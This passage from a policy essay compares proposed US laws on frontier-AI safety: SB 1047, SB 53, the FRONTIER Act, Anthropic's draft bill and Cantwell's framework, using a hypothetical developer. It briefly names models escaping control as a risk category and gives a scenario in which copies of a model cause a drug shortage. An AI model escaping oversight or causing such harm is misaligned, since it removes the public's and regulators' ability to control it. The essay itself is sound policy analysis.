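Audits would help more with precise promises than with vague ones. An auditor can check whether outsiders attacked the filters for four weeks. If Larkfield promised only "appropriate" testing, the auditor can check that somebody made a decision and wrote down the reasons, which is useful but doesn't show the testing was good enough. There is also a danger that passing the audit becomes the goal. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found important safety problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite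 formal compliance.

Negligence law gives companies a reason to make their frameworks specific. A vague framework doesn't lower the standard of care, and a detailed one that Larkfield has followed is useful evidence in its defence. Kierans and colleagues cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear security, which found that thorough records of good governance can greatly reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to AI developers, who lack the detailed public rules and long history of insurance that nuclear operators have.

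The objection is right about SB 53 and supports adding to the law, but it is a weak reason to leave frameworks unenforceable, because a precise promise that a company can break without penalty may protect nobody either. The EU addresses this by letting officials judge the risk itself, so Larkfield gains little from vague wording. This approach depends on the Commission having enough experts to challenge a frontier developer, and the Commission has held these powers only since August.

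American states could make a smaller change without deciding how safe a model must be. They could require each framework to include at least one measurable test for every threshold and safeguard. They could also require a company that changes a test to publish its reasons before the next release instead of up to 30 days afterwards. Larkfield would still choose its own tests and could choose easy ones, but outsiders could see that they were easy, and the attorney general could establish whether Larkfield had passed them.

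## Proposals for a statutory duty of care

A law that only makes companies follow their own frameworks lets them choose how careful to be. Legislators in California and in Congress have considered going further by requiring reasonable care by statute. Frontier developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under negligence law, but nobody can sue over it until someone is hurt.

A statute could let an official demand a safeguard before a model's release. It could also name that official and define what counts as reasonable, which negligence law mostly leaves to juries.

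### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed a bill of this kind, SB 1047, in August 2024. It applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write and implement a safety protocol that satisfied the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other harms of comparable severity.

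An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause such harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, switched to "reasonable care" after AI companies objected. The bill listed four things for a court to consider in judging that care:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether it was worse than, comparable to or better than the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models
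- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm

None of the four was conclusive. Under this test, a court would have judged whether the protocol was adequate as well as whether Larkfield had followed it, so Larkfield would have gained little by promising to test its filters only for "as long as Larkfield considers appropriate".

The state's attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to comply. The developer could have faced fines only if a violation had done harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. That would be $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

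Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not argue that "reasonable care" was too vague.

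Newsom's second objection applies poorly to general-purpose models. Larkfield can't know before release whether a customer will use its model for homework or to write a worm. His first objection applies equally to SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later and which uses the same computing threshold. The main difference is that SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, but doesn't require the framework to be good. If Larkfield tested its filters for only a week, California could have argued under SB 1047 that a week was unreasonably short. Under SB 53, the state has to show that Larkfield had promised more testing or had misled people about what it did.

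### The Senate talks

Three senators revived the idea of a duty of care in 2026: Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They published no text, so the details come from unnamed aides and lobbyists. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a duty to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

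Reuters reported in mid-September that the commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test its models. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas in a negligence suit the injured person has to prove that the developer was careless. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks.

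Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The secretary would be the first to interpret the word, so demands could range from months of testing under a strict secretary to none under one who shared President Trump's preference for self-policing.

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that the senators disagreed over how far to go and who should run the safety tests. According to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), the talks were at a standstill by 29 September, and Cruz said his committee would not act before the November elections because the two parties had not agreed on a bill.

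Democrats then won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their margins as 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. If Trump vetoes a bill, as he has hinted he would, they will need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override him.

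Congress might still agree on a law. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* quotes Cruz hoping that the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. But on 4 December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. The proposals range from incident reporting to a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence. Wiener won a House seat in November and can argue for his own version there. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that he wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for violating them.

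### The rival designs

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and to hire a licensed outside verifier. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Rep. Trahan's office, the verifier would continually assess whether the developer was reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and would have access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

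Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes similar duties to test, publish and report, but a much narrower power to stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could use that power, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, outlined a third approach on 7 October. NIST would write measurable safety standards, and no covered model could be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* reports that she also wants legal accountability for foreseeable harms.

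Amodei's essay of 30 November set out five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists them as risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, evaluators inside every frontier company, a limit on how fast AI may build its own successors, and a power to hold back models whose abilities have advanced faster than their safety.

In the table, the trigger is what would have to be true before the government could stop a model.

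| Design | Duty | Trigger | Enforcer | Power to block | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate talks, September | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm | The government judges the model unsafe, by a test not yet settled | Commerce secretary | Release, with a right to challenge the decision in court | Stops states enforcing laws on certain risks |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish risk plans, report incidents, and satisfy a licensed verifier that catastrophic risk is acceptably low | Imminent catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Commerce Department, with a role for state attorneys general who opt in | Development, release or internal use, by the secretary's emergency order | As introduced, bars new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
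| Anthropic's draft bill | Test models, publish safety plans and reports, accept outside evaluation, report incidents | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Commerce Department | Release or use, only by a judge's order | Overrides some state laws on the same subjects |
| Cantwell's framework | Meet federal safety standards | The model has not passed an independent audit | NIST writes the standards and independent auditors check them | No release before the audit | Not addressed |
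| Amodei's principles | Assess risks before training and internal use, accept testing and resident evaluators, and wait before using a new model to build the next | Unacceptable risk, or abilities past a set threshold without matching safety | A government agency, with licensed testers | Release, training or internal use | Mostly a minimum that states can exceed |

Cantwell's framework requires a developer to wait for an auditor's approval before releasing a model, so slow audits would delay safe models too. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft let a developer release a model unless the government stops it, so a dangerous model could be released if the government acts too slowly.

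The word "imminent" could make the emergency powers very narrow. Suppose Larkfield's model has a 2% chance of enabling a $10 billion attack over the next year. The expected loss is $200 million, which would justify a good deal of precaution under Hand's formula. But if nobody is planning an attack yet, a judge might well decide that the danger isn't imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is close.

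*The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) may cover more than the term "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests, because it defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A 2% risk of an attack is present as soon as the model is on sale, even though the attack itself is unlikely. Larkfield would argue that Congress meant an impending disaster, and a court could agree.

Anthropic's draft is also narrower than what its chief executive has asked for. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Amodei wanted an agency able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk. The company's later draft limited this power to imminent disasters from three causes, but Amodei repeated his broader request in November. Anthropic may have thought Congress was more likely to pass a modest bill. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI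 to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

A good argument for involving a judge is that a government quarrelling with a company might misuse a power to block its products. AFP notes that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But judges can review an order after the government has issued it, as the Senate negotiators discussed. Later review would protect the public while the two sides argue, though the company would lose some sales if the government turned out to be wrong.

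### A risk that no rule foresaw

Suppose a law lists three dangers that developers must test for: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. Larkfield builds a model that orders medicines for hospitals, and the model passes all the required tests. Then an engineer simulates 300 hospitals using it at once. When a rumour of a shortage spreads, each copy sensibly orders extra stock, and together they exhaust the country's supply of an antibiotic in two days.

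Larkfield's staff estimate a 1% chance of this happening within a year, and about 500 deaths if it does. A limit on emergency orders would cost $2 million and cut the chance to 0.1%. The limit would avoid 4.5 expected deaths at roughly $440,000 each, far less than American agencies normally consider worth spending to save a life.

Under the fixed list, Larkfield can release the model without the limit. No one has built a weapon or attacked a computer, and every copy is doing what its hospital asked. A judge could not stop the release under a law like Anthropic's draft, because the danger comes from none of the three causes the draft names. Cantwell wants NIST to update its standards regularly, but an auditor would have no standard to apply until those standards covered this case. Under a general duty of care, the commerce secretary could ask what Larkfield had done about the simulation, and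 Larkfield would have no good answer.

The general duty works here only if the statute defines the harm broadly. SB 1047 might have covered the shortage as a harm of comparable severity. The Senate's version might not, since Cruz described his work with Thune and Klobuchar as dealing with catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. Someone would also need to have run the simulation, and the secretary would have to hear about it, perhaps from the engineer. Reasonable care can include looking for new dangers, but it is hard to say how much looking is enough.

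Fixed rules work better than a general duty of care for familiar dangers. If a rule required a second person to check the network settings before a hacking test, an inspector could verify compliance in minutes. That precaution might have prevented Anthropic's break-ins. Under a general duty alone, Anthropic and the government could argue for months about whether it was reasonable to have only one person check.

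A good statute would probably combine specific rules for known dangers with a general duty of care for everything else. It would also need to make clear that following the rules doesn't prove a company has met the duty, or companies would treat the rules as all they had to do. Amodei, as quoted by thezvi, takes this position on lawsuits, saying that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability.

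Fathom points out that the FRONTIER Act sets one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and leaves the testing methods to competing verifiers, who can lose their licences if their work proves unreliable. The methods can therefore improve without a new law, which fits Karnofsky's advice that policymakers should encourage continuous revision. But developers would hire their own verifiers and might prefer lenient ones, and the government might not discover that a verifier was too lenient until something has gone wrong.

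### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that "reasonable care" is too vague to guide a developer. Choi writes that the standard works less well where experts disagree, and that years of attempts to define reasonable software development have failed. However, developers already face this vagueness in negligence law, and a statute can reduce it by listing factors, as SB 1047 did. Choi also sees some grounds for optimism, because there are few frontier developers and they use similar methods. An agency could publish examples of good and bad practice, and let Larkfield ask before a release whether its testing was enough.

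Hindsight could also bias courts. If 100 developers each accept a 1% risk for good reasons, about one of them will have a disaster, and a court will see only that one. The risk will look much more obvious than it did beforehand. This is a stronger objection to lawsuits after an accident than to a duty that officials enforce before release, when nobody knows the outcome. A dated record of what Larkfield showed the commerce secretary would also help a court later assess the decision by what Larkfield knew at the time. But officials are biased toward caution, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely notice a useful product they delayed.

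Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears the leading companies will write the rules to keep others out. He argues that laws aimed at companies with "armies of lawyers" protect those companies from new competitors. As Baker Botts describes it, however, the framework on which Anthropic based its draft would exempt small companies. It covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, so a start-up would bear none of the costs until it outgrew those limits.

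Le Pogam's worry is more convincing if it is about weak rules. The leading companies know most about the technology and will have a large say in what counts as reasonable, especially if a court compares each company with its competitors. They could all come to treat a week of testing as enough, without any explicit agreement. Hand's ruling against the tug owners shows that a court can find an industry's common practice inadequate, and a statute could state explicitly that common practice is not a defence.

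A duty of care would also slow some releases. If it follows Hand's formula, it should delay a release only when the harm avoided outweighs the burden of delay, including the benefits users lose. Amodei's speed limit is a bigger imposition. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. If each generation takes ten weeks to build and depends entirely on the one before, that wait would roughly halve the pace of progress.

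That rule is meant to slow developers down, so its supporters have to argue that the delay is worthwhile. The usual objection is that China would catch up. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Two or three waits could use up a six-month lead if nothing else changed. In practice the loss would be smaller, because developers could keep using their older models. Amodei would also tighten controls on chip exports and limit Chinese access to foreign data centres, to slow Chinese developers at the same time.

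The hardest dispute is over state law. Industry groups want a single national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the trade group CCIA that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, and few of those laws concern frontier safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) names only California, New York and Illinois as states whose frontier safety laws the House proposal would replace with federal rules.

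On 19 November, Trahan moved closer to the states' position by releasing an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted by Lotz), although Anthropic's October draft would override some state laws.

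Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose federal law requires an annual audit, and a state requires four weeks of attacks by outside testers but no audit. Neither law is clearly stronger as a whole. Congress could avoid the problem by comparing the laws one requirement at a time, so that Larkfield would have to complete both the audit and the outside testing.

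A federal minimum also protects the public if the federal enforcer does nothing, because states can still enforce their own laws. Under the Senate proposal, the duty would depend largely on the commerce secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. If Congress also stopped California from enforcing its own law, and the secretary chose not to ask for proof, Larkfield could face a weaker threat of enforcement than it does now.
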